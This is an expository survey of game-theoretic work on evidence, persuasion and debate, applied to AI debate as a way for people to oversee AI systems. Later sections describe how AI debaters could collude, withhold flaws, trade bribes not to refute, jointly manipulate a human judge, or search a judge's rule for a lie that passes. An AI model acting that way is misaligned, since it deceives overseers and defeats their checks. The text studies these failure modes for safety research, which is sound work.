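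If the dean doesn't commit to a salary policy, professors with good news show it and earn 90. The rest show nothing and earn 50, their average value. Professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so the dean would like to pay them less. But a professor will show a rejection letter only if he earns at least as much as he would by showing nothing. Committing to a salary policy therefore doesn't help the dean.

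Hart and colleagues' general theorem requires that everyone can reveal the whole truth. It also requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. All types must want the highest possible reward. Whatever the judge believes, her expected payoff must vary smoothly with the reward, rise to a single peak and then fall.

They also assume that people lean slightly toward the truth. Someone who would earn as much by revealing everything as by hiding something reveals everything, and each person has a tiny chance of revealing everything regardless, perhaps by accident. Suppose a professor with only good news is worth 102 and one with both good and bad news is worth 42. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone earns the average of 60, because the dean would assume that anyone who showed good news was hiding bad news. But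 if people occasionally reveal everything, good news shown alone would come from someone with nothing to hide. The dean would pay 102 for it, so professors with good news would start showing it and the equilibrium would fail.

Under these conditions, the only truth-leaning equilibrium outcome is the same as the outcome of the best binding policy. Hart and colleagues show that this result can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. For example, suppose half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad news, are worth 30, and want a salary as close as possible to 50. Without commitment, nobody shows anything and everyone earns 45. The dean does better by promising 30 for bad news and 70 for silence. A professor with bad news is equally happy with either salary, so he can reveal the truth and be paid exactly what he is worth. But the dean must then keep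 his promise to pay 70 to a silent professor he knows is worth 60.

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to silence. American courts do not let a judge or jury count a defendant's silence against him. In the model, the judge counts it against him in equilibrium, and the best binding policy leads to the same result, so they conclude that courts should allow this inference. The model leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

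### Several parties with separate information

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to any number of parties. In one example, a dean has one post to give and several departments want it. Each department knows how valuable the post would be there and may have evidence of this.

In the simplest version, a department can either prove its exact value or prove nothing. The dean estimates the value of a department that shows no evidence, knowing it would hide a low value. Suppose this estimate is 50 for history and 40 for physics. One of the best rules gives history the post unless physics proves a value above 50 and history cannot prove a still higher value. The dean would make the same choice without promising to follow the rule, because the rule gives the post to the department with the higher expected value.

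The theorem requires each party's information to be independent of the others', and each party must be able to present all its evidence at once. All types of a party must rank the possible decisions in the same order or its exact reverse. The judge's payoff must be a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs, plus a term that depends only on her decision. The weight on each party may depend on that party's information and may be negative.

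Under these conditions, Ben-Porath and colleagues find a best rule that requires neither commitment nor randomness. Each party's best strategy also stays the same whatever the others say, so the order in which they speak doesn't affect the outcome. The order does matter in the five-aspect debate, because both debaters know the same facts.

None of these general theorems covers a debate between two opponents who know the same facts and can show only some of them. Glazer and Rubinstein's theorems allow strict limits on evidence but involve only one speaker. Hart and colleagues also have one speaker, and both they and Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that each party can show everything. The evidence that commitment is unnecessary in such a debate comes from the five-aspect example.

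### Training rewards and habits of judging

In OpenAI's proposal, the training reward depends on a human's choice of winner. If a fixed program assigned the reward, it would apply the same rule every time, even when the arguments made the losing answer more likely to be correct. This would bind the developer during the training run, though she could still change the program before the next one. Announcing a rule would achieve little unless the program followed it, because training depends on the rewards a system actually receives.

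In training, the speaker's reward can also be separate from the judge's decision. The employer with two posts had to turn away every candidate without a certificate, although she knew they were suited to the senior post. A developer could withhold the reward when a system stays silent and still act on what it learned from the silence. This would work only if the system was trying to earn the reward and had no stake in the decision.

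A person's habit of judging is less binding, because nobody enforces it and a judge who stops to think may abandon it. Suppose debater 1 shows aspect 1 and debater 2 answers with aspect 3. A judge who takes these arguments at face value sees one aspect on each side and three unknown, so she considers the debate even. She would also consider it even if debater 2 answered with aspect 2, although the two debates have different winners under the best rule. To follow the rule by her own reasoning, she has to work out what each reply reveals, whereas a judge bound to the rule can look up the winner in a table.

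## What an opponent adds: claims that can be refuted

In the five-aspect model, a debater can only show aspects that favor him. He can't claim without proof that others do, and under that restriction the best debate makes three mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein mention in a comment on their proof that allowing claims removes all three, even though the judge sees at most one proved fact.

### Three claims and one refutation

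Debater 1 names three aspects and claims that they all favor him. He offers no proof and can lie. Debater 2 wins if he can show that one of the three actually favors debater 2. Otherwise, debater 1 wins.

Suppose at least three aspects favor debater 1, as in state {1, 2, 4}. He names 1, 2 and 4, debater 2 cannot refute any of them, and debater 1 wins. If at most two aspects favor him, as in {1, 2}, any three he names must include 3, 4 or 5, so debater 2 shows that this aspect does not favor debater 1 and wins. The judge decides correctly in all 32 states, and sees no proof at all in the 16 where debater 1 wins.

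These claims are refutable, meaning that a debater can make them when they are false, but an opponent can then show that they are false. The judge doesn't need to bind herself to the rule either, because if debater 1 deserves to win, he will name three true aspects. If his list is refuted, he must therefore deserve to lose.

Debater 2 helps the judge by choosing which claim to check, since he knows which claims are false. Without him, if the judge checked one of the three claims at random, a debater with two aspects would get away with his lie two times in three, and a debater with one aspect would do so one time in three. That adds up to 10 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or more than eight mistakes. The employer in the hiring example benefited in the same way when the rival could direct her call to the bad job.

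Adding aspects doesn't make the debate less accurate. With 21 aspects, debater 1 claims 11 and debater 2 still needs to disprove only one. Chevaleyre and Maudet's single speaker had to prove nine aspects, and the judge was still wrong about 8 percent of the time. The judge must listen to all 11 claims, so the method reduces the amount of proof needed but not necessarily the length of the debate.

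### A concession that works as a claim

As discussed earlier under concessions, the judge can also avoid all mistakes without allowing lies if the rules let debater 1 show that an aspect favors his opponent. For each opening, the table lists the aspects that must favor debater 1 for it to win.

| Aspect | To win by showing that it favors him | To win by conceding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {2, 3, 5} |
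| 2 | {2, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |
| 3 | {3, 4, 5} | {2, 4, 5} |
| 4 | {1, 4, 5} | {1, 3, 5} |
| 5 | {1, 2, 5} | {1, 2, 4} |

Each of the ten possible sets of three aspects appears exactly once. If four or five aspects favor debater 1, he has three in a row on the circle, so he can use an opening from the middle column.

This debate works like the first one, except that debater 1 makes his claims in code. By conceding aspect 5, he in effect claims aspects 1, 2 and 4, and debater 2 wins by refuting one of those claims. A judge who took the concession at face value would think that debater 1 had only hurt his own case.

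### Half-truths from both sides

Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters know everything and want opposite outcomes. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked more generally whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Their parties can withhold facts but can't lie.

A single speaker may be enough if the judge is suspicious. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, gives an example in which the truth is a number from 1 to 10. The speaker knows it is 3 and wants the judge to think it is as high as possible. He can report any range that contains 3. If the judge announces that she will assume the lowest number in the range, his best report is a range that starts at 3, and she learns the truth.

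To do this, she has to know which way the speaker wants to push her. Suppose she instead takes his report of "3 to 10" at face value and guesses the middle, 6.5. An opponent who wants a low number would then report "1 to 3". Only 3 fits both reports, so she gets the right answer without thinking about either party's motives.

Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, the condition for full disclosure is that in every state, some party wants that state to be known.

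Having several parties is not enough. If both wanted a high number, they would both report "3 to 10" and the judge would guess 6.5 again. Or suppose two drug companies compete for a doctor's business, and both drugs have the same little-known side effect. Each company would expose a fault in the other's drug, but not one that its own drug shares. The doctor can ask why nobody mentioned the side effect only if he already knows about it. If he doesn't, competition doesn't help him. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings the judge needs both competition and skepticism.

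The result also depends on the ban on lying. If lying were allowed, Sanchirico's speaker would say that the number is exactly 10, his opponent would say that it is exactly 1, and the judge would learn nothing from either.

### How little the opponent has to prove

Refutation can solve this problem with surprisingly little evidence. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they say. They ask when a judge can reach the truth while knowing very little about the parties' preferences or strategies.

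Lipman illustrates the idea with two lawyers arguing over damages. Lawyer 1 wants a large award and has no evidence. Lawyer 2 wants a small award and can disprove only one figure, and only if it is false. Lawyer 1 names a figure, and lawyer 2 may then disprove it and name another. The judge awards lawyer 1's figure unless lawyer 2 disproves it, in which case she awards lawyer 2's figure.

Suppose the damages could be any multiple of $10,000 up to $100,000, and are actually $60,000. If lawyer 1 asks for $100,000, lawyer 2 disproves that figure and names $10,000. The same would happen with any other false figure, so lawyer 1 does best by asking for $60,000, which lawyer 2 cannot disprove. The judge learns the exact damages, although lawyer 2's evidence could have ruled out only one of the ten possible figures. She doesn't need to know the range of possible damages or which lawyer wants more.

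The order matters because lawyer 2 has to hear the claim before he decides what to disprove. Lipman notes that the judge cannot learn the truth in this way if both lawyers move at once.

Lipman and Seppi argue that when the parties' preferences conflict, one party always has a reason to correct a mistaken conclusion. But that party must also be able to correct it. If lawyer 2 could disprove any false figure except $100,000, lawyer 1 would always ask for $100,000.

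The judge must also stick to a harsh rule. After a refutation, she awards $10,000 on lawyer 2's word alone. Suppose she found this unreasonable and instead awarded the average of the nine remaining figures. If the true damages were $20,000, lawyer 1 could claim $100,000, let lawyer 2 refute him, and collect $50,000. The rule prevents this, but it also penalizes honest mistakes. If lawyer 1 sincerely claims $70,000 when the damages are $60,000, he gets $10,000.

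Competition between opposed parties reveals less of the truth when lying is penalized but still possible. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari 2023) studies two fully informed parties with conflicting interests who face larger penalties for bigger lies. In the equilibria it characterizes, the decision maker learns only part of the truth.

### When silence may be innocent

A party may also fail to answer because he has no evidence. Hyun Song Shin studied this problem in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994). As Glazer and Rubinstein describe the model, a judge tries to decide as accurately as possible how much one party owes the other. For each possible amount, each party may or may not learn whether the debt is at least that large. The parties can hide what they know but can't falsify it, and they present their evidence at the same time. In the equilibrium Shin found, each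 party reports only the facts that help him.

The judge might then learn that the debt is at least $40 and less than $80. To choose an amount in between, she has to consider which party would have been more likely to have further evidence if it existed.

In a version with two possible amounts, the defendant owes either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. If he owes the money, the plaintiff can prove it 90 percent of the time. If he owes nothing, he can prove it 50 percent of the time. When neither produces proof, the probability that he owes the money is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six, so the judge should rule for the defendant. The burden of proof falls on the plaintiff because he would probably have had evidence if his claim were true.

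The judge is wrong in 5 percent of all cases, the ones where the defendant owes the money but the plaintiff can't prove it. She would be just as accurate without hearing the defendant, since she rules for him whenever the plaintiff has no proof. An opponent with worse access to evidence may therefore not make a yes-or-no decision any more accurate.

The judge needs to know how likely each side is to have evidence. If she mistakenly put the burden on the defendant, she would rule for the plaintiff whenever nobody had proof, and she would be wrong 25 percent of the time.

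### Advocates who go looking for evidence

If someone has to search for the evidence, the judge could hire a neutral investigator instead of listening to two advocates. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole compare these arrangements in *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a decision maker can act in favor of one of two opposing causes or keep the status quo. She wants to act only if there is evidence for one cause but not the other. She can pay people according to her decision, but not directly for the evidence they find.

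Suppose a search for evidence for either cause costs $1 and succeeds with probability 1/4, independently of the other search. A neutral investigator gets paid if the decision maker acts for either cause. If he makes one search, he has a 1/4 chance of being paid. If he makes both, he is paid when exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. The second search adds only 1/8 to his chance of being paid because it may turn up evidence that cancels out what he already has. To make it worthwhile, the decision maker has to offer him $8. His expected pay is then $3 for searches that cost $2.

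Each of the two advocates is paid only if the decision goes his way. If both search, each has a 3/16 chance of winning, and an advocate who doesn't search has no chance. A payment of $16/3 is enough to make each search. The expected cost is $1 per advocate, or $2 in total.

The advantage grows as evidence becomes easier to find. If each search succeeds half the time, the neutral investigator has a 1/2 chance of being paid whether he makes one search or two, so no payment tied to the decision will get him to make both. If he finds evidence for each cause, he is paid only if he hides one piece. Advocates are also tempted to hide evidence that hurts their side, but each has an opponent looking for it.

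The argument fails if the decision maker can pay for evidence directly. She could offer a neutral investigator $4 for each piece of evidence he finds, and he would make both searches for an expected $2. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, relates the choice to how much discretion the decision maker has. More discretion gives her more flexibility but requires the interested parties to gather the information themselves.

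When presenting evidence is costly, competition can leave the judge worse off with two parties than with one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more information to bring the other's belief closer to his own, on average. A party who thinks the judge underrates his case may therefore expect his opponent's evidence to correct her a little, which gives him less reason to present his own.

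### Debaters who can both gain

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, the AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argues that AI debate has to be a zero-sum game. He sees debate as a way for people to find hidden flaws in an AI system's answer. A second system gets the reward if it exposes a flaw, and the first gets it otherwise. This can help because a person may recognize a flaw she would not have found herself.

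Kovařík warns that sensible-looking changes to the rewards could ruin this arrangement. Suppose two debaters have equal chances of winning, and one notices a fatal flaw in the other's proposal that is hard to explain. If he points it out, there is a 10 percent chance that the judge becomes confused. If the judge doesn't become confused, his chance of winning rises to 55 percent. When confusion leads to a draw worth half a win, speaking up gives him 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, which is better than the 0.5 he gets by keeping quiet. But if the developer tries to make debates clearer by having both sides lose when a debate is inconclusive, speaking up gives him only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, and he does better to keep quiet about the flaw.

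Rewarding both debaters for good proposals creates a similar conflict. Each then benefits if the judge approves both answers, and has less reason to tell her what is wrong with the other debater's answer.

Even debaters who want opposite verdicts can make deals if one cares more about winning than the other. Suppose a win is worth $10 to debater 1 and $4 to debater 2. If debater 1's list contains a false claim, he can pay $6 to debater 2 not to refute it, and both are better off. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model such collusion as bargaining over what the decision maker will learn, with a default outcome if the parties cannot agree. When one party's gain always equals the other's loss and they have the same beliefs, no agreement can benefit both.

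A deal is especially harmful when it lets each party block disclosure. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two team members each want to make a good impression. If either member can reveal the team's results without the other's consent, the judge learns all the results. If both have to agree, they reveal the results only when doing so makes both look better than the judge would otherwise assume.

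The debate procedure may offer some protection against collusion. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that only one arrangement is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal: a manager consults agents with opposed interests publicly, one after the other. She needs neither commitment nor a mediator.

### Opposite goals, different beliefs

One commenter on Kovařík's post objected that a developer can give two systems opposed rewards without giving them opposed goals. In training, one system might win when a finger presses a button, and the other when no current flows through a wire. The first could learn to want the button pressed, and the second to want no current in the wire. They could then cooperate to persuade a person to cut the wire and press the button. Kovařík replied that making a system care only about winning with words is a problem for any advanced AI, with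 or without debate. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely on the other debater to solve it.

The commenter also pointed out that systems with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if their beliefs differ. Suppose each debater is 80 percent sure that some experiment will favor its side, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning the argument. Both would rather persuade the judge to let the experiment decide, even if the experiment has nothing to do with the question. In Kovařík's own example, you believe a piece of chocolate is safe and your enemy believes it is poisoned, so you both want you to eat it. He expects that using two copies of the same system would prevent most of these cases, because the copies would start with the same beliefs.

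### When one debater knows or can prove less

Copies would also have equal ability, which is necessary according to another comment on the post. Kovařík agreed but doubted that it would be enough, because some false claims may be easier to defend than to attack, which would give equally skilled debaters unequal chances of winning.

In the debate with three claims, suppose debater 2 knows the truth but can't always prove it. He has proof for each aspect in his favor with probability 0.8, independently, and debater 1 doesn't know which proofs he has. When debater 1 has two aspects in his favor, he has to make one false claim, which goes unrefuted with probability 0.2. With one aspect he has to make two false claims, and with none he has to make three. The expected number of mistakes is 10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2² + 0.2³, or about 2.2, all in favor of debater 1. If debater 2 has each proof with probability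 0.5, the number rises to about 6.4.

If debater 1 can prove every aspect that is in his favor, the judge can avoid these mistakes by swapping the roles, so that debater 2 makes the list and debater 1 tries to refute it. Debater 2 can take this role because the debater who makes the claims doesn't need any proof, as the lawyer without evidence showed.

Swapping roles does not solve the problem if debater 2 lacks knowledge rather than proof. As the refuter, he may miss a false claim that he could have disproved. If he makes the list instead, he may include an aspect that doesn't favor him when three others do, and lose a debate he deserved to win. The judge can't tell his error from a lie, and the rule treats them the same way.

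## Rules that work because lying is difficult

If nobody has evidence and the judge can't check any facts, a speaker can lie to her without being refuted. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) ask whether she can still tell deserving speakers from undeserving ones by relying on the skill it takes to invent a story that passes. They begin with a true story about a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told a would-be customer that only people meeting a friend inside could still get in, so he claimed to be meeting a friend, a lie he would not have thought of otherwise. A judge who announces her conditions may likewise teach people how to lie, so she has to choose conditions that help deserving speakers and mislead undeserving ones.

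### A test for consistent preferences

In the paper's main example, a search committee wants candidates with transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. It asks each candidate to compare *a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *a* with *c*. Six of the eight possible sets of answers are ordinary rankings. The other two are cycles, such as preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The committee must announce in advance which answers it will accept, and it can't verify any of them.

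If it only rules out cycles, everyone passes. Rubinstein (2021) explains why in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*. A candidate with the cycle above breaks the condition "if you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you must prefer *a* to *c*". He changes his last answer to satisfy it, and now appears to have the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*.

The committee does better with four conditions, two of which seem odd:

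1. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you must prefer *a* to *c*.
2. If you prefer *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *c* to *a*.
3. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *c*, you must prefer *c* to *b*.
4. If you prefer *c* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *a* to *b*.

Only the four rankings with *b* in first or last place satisfy all of them. Candidates whose true answers break a condition try to repair them as before:

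| True preferences | Condition broken | What the candidate tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ranking with *b* first or last | none | the truth | passes |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 3 | *a*, *c*, *b* | passes |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 4 | *c*, *a*, *b* | passes |
| *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* | 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | fails |
| *c* over *b*, *b* over *a*, *a* over *c* | 2 | *c*, *b*, *a* | fails |

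All six candidates with transitive preferences pass, and the two with cycles fail. Two of the deserving candidates have to lie, and no other set of conditions would avoid this. Changing any one answer turns a cycle into a ranking, so if the committee accepted every ranking, a candidate with a cycle would pass once he changed his answers to satisfy the condition he had violated.

### How the speaker searches

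The general model has *K* aspects, each true or false, and all 2^*K* states are possible. The judge wants to accept the speaker if the state belongs to a set *A* and to reject him otherwise. She announces a codex, a list of conditions, and commits to accepting the speaker if the state he declares violates none of them.

Each condition requires one aspect to have a certain value if certain other aspects have certain values. The "if" part must mention at least one aspect, because an unconditional requirement would help every speaker lie, as the hostess's did. The codex must also be coherent, which means that two conditions that can apply to the same state must not require opposite values of the same aspect.

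The speaker first checks whether his true state satisfies the codex, and declares it if it does. If it doesn't, he finds a condition that it violates, changes the aspect in the "then" part, and declares the new state if it satisfies the codex. Otherwise, he goes back to the true state and tries another violated condition. If he has tried them all without success, he declares the truth. The formal definition also lets him change several aspects at once, as long as a condition calls for each change and the "if" part of that condition mentions only aspects he leaves unchanged.

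Let *T* be the set of states that satisfy the codex, and *P* the set of states from which the speaker can reach *T* in this way, including the states in *T*. The codex implements the judge's goal if *P* = *A*. It implements the goal truthfully if *T* = *P* = *A*, so that no deserving speaker has to lie. Following a codex that implements her goal leads to no mistakes, so the judge never has a reason to break her promise to follow it.

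Both the wording of a codex and the answers it accepts matter. Suppose an employer asks people whether their attitude to each of three scenarios is positive or negative, and wants only those with the same attitude to all three. Each codex below accepts only the answers +++ and −−−.

| Codex | Who passes |
|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first | everyone |
| The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second | everyone except +−− and −++ |
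| With the scenarios in a circle, if two consecutive answers differ, the next must match the later of the two | only +++ and −−− |

Under the last codex, a speaker whose true answers are +−− tries ++−, which also fails. A speaker whose true answers are ++− tries −+−, and the sequence continues through −++, −−+ and +−+ back to +−−. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies", in which each undeserving type imitates another undeserving type.

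### When the judge can achieve her goal

Two states are neighbors if they differ in exactly one aspect. Undeserving states belong to the same group if a chain of undeserving neighbors connects them. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the judge can achieve her goal truthfully if and only if every such group contains a loop. Speakers whose states are on the loop then imitate the next state around it, and the others imitate a neighbor closer to the loop. Without a loop, the chain of imitation would have to end at a deserving state, and the speaker who got there would satisfy the codex.

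If some deserving speakers may have to lie, the judge can also handle a group that has no loop. One of the group's states must have a deserving neighbor that itself has another deserving neighbor. The codex rejects the first deserving state and directs speakers of that type to claim the second. An undeserving speaker can reach only the first. The committee used this method to stop the candidate with a cycle at *a*, *b*, *c*, while the candidate who really had that ranking moved on to *a*, *c*, *b*.

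Some goals are impossible for any codex to achieve. Suppose an employer describes a dilemma with three possible solutions and wants people who find exactly one of them appropriate. Someone who finds none appropriate can change any one answer and appear to qualify. His neighbors, the profiles that differ from his by one answer, are all deserving, but none of them has a deserving neighbor, so no codex can reject him and still accept everyone it should.

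With at least three aspects, the judge can always achieve her goal truthfully if fewer than *K* states are deserving. If at most *K* states are undeserving, she can achieve it, though some deserving speakers may have to lie. She can also achieve it truthfully if a speaker deserves to win when at least *m* aspects favor him, where *m* is three or more.

This last result applies to the five-aspect problem, where the 16 undeserving states are those in which at most two aspects favor the speaker. Ten of them form the loop {1}, {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3}, {3}, {3, 4}, {4}, {4, 5}, {5}, {5, 1}, and the other six can all lead to it. For example, a speaker with aspects 1 and 2 satisfies the "if" part of the condition "if aspect 2 favors you and 3, 4 and 5 do not, then 1 must not favor you". He therefore claims only aspect 2, and loses. With 16 such conditions, one for each undeserving state, the judge decides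 correctly in all 32 states without an opponent or any proof. The best sequential debate with hard evidence made three mistakes, but its debaters could plan perfectly.

### How people searched

Glazer and Rubinstein tested their assumptions online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They then had to imagine that they badly wanted to enter a lottery, and that the organizers would ask the same questions but could not verify the answers. To enter, they had to give answers that satisfied six conditions.

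All three versions of the conditions accepted the same two of the eight possible sets of answers. The table shows how many people gave one of those two sets, grouped by what they had first said about themselves.

| Codex | Could pass by telling the truth | Could pass by following a condition | Should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (545 people) | 80% | 54% | 36% |
| Second (240 people) | 88% | 63% | 45% |
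| Third (126 people) | 81% | no such types | 34% |

People's true answers clearly affected their chances, as the model assumes. With the first codex, the median time for those who passed was 125 seconds in the first group, 157 in the second and 317 in the third. Of the 97 people in the second group who passed, 68 percent gave the acceptable answers that the conditions pointed to, whereas choosing at random between the two acceptable sets would give an expected 50 percent. With the second codex, 65 percent of the 78 who passed in that group gave the answers the conditions pointed to.

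However, the codexes screened people poorly. With the third, a judge would have accepted 34 undeserving participants and rejected about five deserving ones, for a total of about 39 mistakes. She would have made only 26 by rejecting everyone. With the second, she would have made about 80 mistakes, compared with 65 if she had accepted everyone. Only with the first would she have made fewer mistakes than by asking nothing, about 197 instead of 261. A time limit might have helped, since more than half of the undeserving people who passed the first codex took over five minutes.

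### Questionnaires that are hard to fake

In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) consider a liar who abandons his true state altogether. The judge asks yes-or-no questions and accepts exactly the responses that honest deserving speakers would give. Honest speakers answer truthfully without thinking about the outcome. The other speakers are manipulators, who don't know which responses she accepts but notice patterns in them. A gatecrasher might similarly notice that every guest in a white uniform wears a navy emblem, without being able to copy any guest's whole outfit.

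A manipulator of rank *d* notices every pattern in which the answers to at most *d* questions determine the answer to another. He then chooses at random among all responses that fit these patterns, so his chance of passing is the number of accepted responses divided by the number that fit. The judge's first priority is to classify honest speakers correctly, and her second is to make this chance as small as possible.

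Suppose she wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If she asks about each field directly, she accepts four of the eight possible responses. A manipulator of rank 0 sees no pattern and passes half the time. A manipulator of rank 1 notices that anyone who denies interest in one field must claim interest in the other two. Only the four accepted responses fit this pattern, so he always passes.

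She could instead ask whether the scholar knows *Sex and Reason*, *The Book Club Murder* and *Which Road to the Past?* These books cover law and economics, law and history, and economics and history, respectively. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that a scholar knows a book only if he is interested in both of its fields, so a deserving scholar knows either one book or all three. No single answer determines another, so a manipulator of rank 1 passes only half the time.

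Adding four questions, each describing one of the four acceptable combinations of interests, lowers his chance to one in three. He notices that a yes to any of these questions determines all the other answers, which gives him the four accepted responses. But if he answers no to all four, he sees no restriction on the three questions about books, so another eight responses seem possible. Only four of these 12 responses are acceptable, and no questionnaire does better against a manipulator of rank 1. Adding a badly chosen question, though, can raise a manipulator's chance of passing.

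If there are many deserving types, she can nearly eliminate successful lying. She chooses questions so that for any *d* + 1 of them, every combination of answers appears in some accepted response. A manipulator of rank *d* then finds no pattern in the accepted responses and has to guess. With *n* deserving types and *q* questions, his chance of passing is at most *n*/2^*q*. With 1,000 deserving types and 30 such questions, the chance is less than one in a million. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed rank, the lowest achievable chance falls toward zero extremely fast as *n* grows. They did not test this model on people.

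The judge must also hide the purpose of the questions. A manipulator who recognized which fields the books connected could work out which scholars the judge wanted and answer as one of them would.

### A speaker who can search the whole rule

Both models work only if passing is easier for deserving speakers than for undeserving ones. In the 2012 model, this difference comes entirely from the assumption that liars start from the truth. Rubinstein notes that without this assumption, the judge could not tell the two kinds of speaker apart.

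A slightly more persistent speaker defeats some of the rules. Suppose that after a failed attempt he treats his new answers as if they were true and repairs those. The candidate with cyclical preferences then goes from *a*, *b*, *c* to *a*, *c*, *b* and passes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that against such a speaker, the judge can achieve exactly the goals that she could achieve truthfully, which do not include the search committee's goal. The circle of lies still works, because a speaker who follows it one step at a time never leaves it.

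A speaker who can search the whole codex can persuade the judge whatever the truth is, because any codex that lets deserving speakers pass must accept at least one state, which he can find and declare. *P* then includes every state, so both of the 2012 paper's results about which goals are achievable fail, except in the trivial cases where the judge wants to accept everyone or no one. In the five-aspect problem, the 16 conditions would lead to 16 mistakes, as many as accepting everyone. The speaker wouldn't need to search, because he could claim that all five aspects favor him.

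Searching a large codex can be hard, because finding a state that satisfies an arbitrary list of conditions is an NP-complete problem. Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel used this fact in 1990 to model the difficulty of lying. A deserving speaker who can pass by telling the truth avoids the search, though an honest party who had to work out the truth might face a hard search too. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular codex may have an easy solution, as the five-aspect one does.

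In the 2014 model, a manipulator of rank *n* − 1 or higher always passes, whatever the questionnaire. With four acceptable kinds of scholar, rank 3 is enough. The judge can make successful lying rare only if the number of deserving types is large compared with the manipulator's rank, and she loses that guarantee if his rank grows as fast as the number of types. She still classifies honest speakers correctly, but their honesty is an assumption of the model. A deserving speaker who distrusts the questionnaire and tries to game it has no better chance than an undeserving one.

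## Choosing the winner in AI debates with limited evidence

A capable AI system might well be able to search a judge's whole rule for a lie that passes. Two papers on AI debate rely on hard evidence, as Glazer and Rubinstein did in 2001, instead of the difficulty of lying. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey ask when debate leads to the truth if the judge hears only a few facts and takes them at face value. Heckett and Conitzer let the judge choose the rule that decides who wins, and look for rules that rarely pick the wrong side. Neither paper cites Glazer and Rubinstein's work on debate, but the judge's problem is similar enough that we can compare the results directly.

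### How feature debate works

In Kovařík and Carey's "feature debate", the world is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The right answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true, and it depends on some of the features. Both debaters know the value of every feature. Each gives an answer without seeing the other's, and one is picked at random to argue first. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*.

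The debaters cannot lie about an aspect. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that the judge can check one aspect per debate. If a debater lied, his opponent would point it out, and the judge would check the claim and penalize him.

The judge knows how likely each possible world is. She rules out the worlds that don't fit what she has seen and averages the right answer over the rest. If her final estimate is *e* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, debater 1 scores |*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|, and debater 2 scores the negative of that. For example, if they answered 0.9 and 0.3 and her final estimate is 0.7, debater 1 scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

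So the debater with the higher answer tries to push the judge's estimate up, and the other tries to push it down. Suppose that with best play her estimate ends at 0.4 if the debater pushing down speaks last, and at 0.8 if the debater pushing up speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.8. Against an opponent who answers inside this range, a debater who answers outside it loses, on average, half the distance between his answer and the range. All answers inside the range do equally well. If the truth is 0.5, a debater loses nothing by answering 0.8, so the error can be as large as 0.3.

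### One fact too many

If the answer depends on at most *N* aspects, *N* rounds are enough for either debater to reveal all of them alone, so an honest debater can bring the judge to the exact truth whatever his opponent does. *N* rounds no longer guarantee this when the answer depends on *N* + 1 aspects. Kovařík and Carey construct one question where the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible, and another where the average error is 1/2.

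The worst case is a question about whether several things are all true. Suppose an argument has ten steps, all correct. The honest debater has to show all ten, while his opponent can spend turns on irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks each unseen step independently has a 1/2 chance of being correct, her estimate that the whole argument is correct is 1/2 after she sees nine correct steps and 1/32 after five. Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 by using aspects that can take any value between 0 and 1, and asking whether *N* + 1 of them all equal exactly 1. Until the judge has seen the last one, she gives it no chance of being exactly 1, so she is certain of the wrong answer.

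This result depends heavily on what she expects. If she thought each of the ten steps was 95 percent likely to be correct, her estimate would be 95 percent after nine steps and 77 percent after five.

Refutable claims would also remove the difficulty, because the honest debater could claim all ten steps and leave his opponent to find a false one. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success, though feature debate leaves them out. In their example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The debate continues until one of them contradicts himself or makes a claim about a single pixel that the judge can check.

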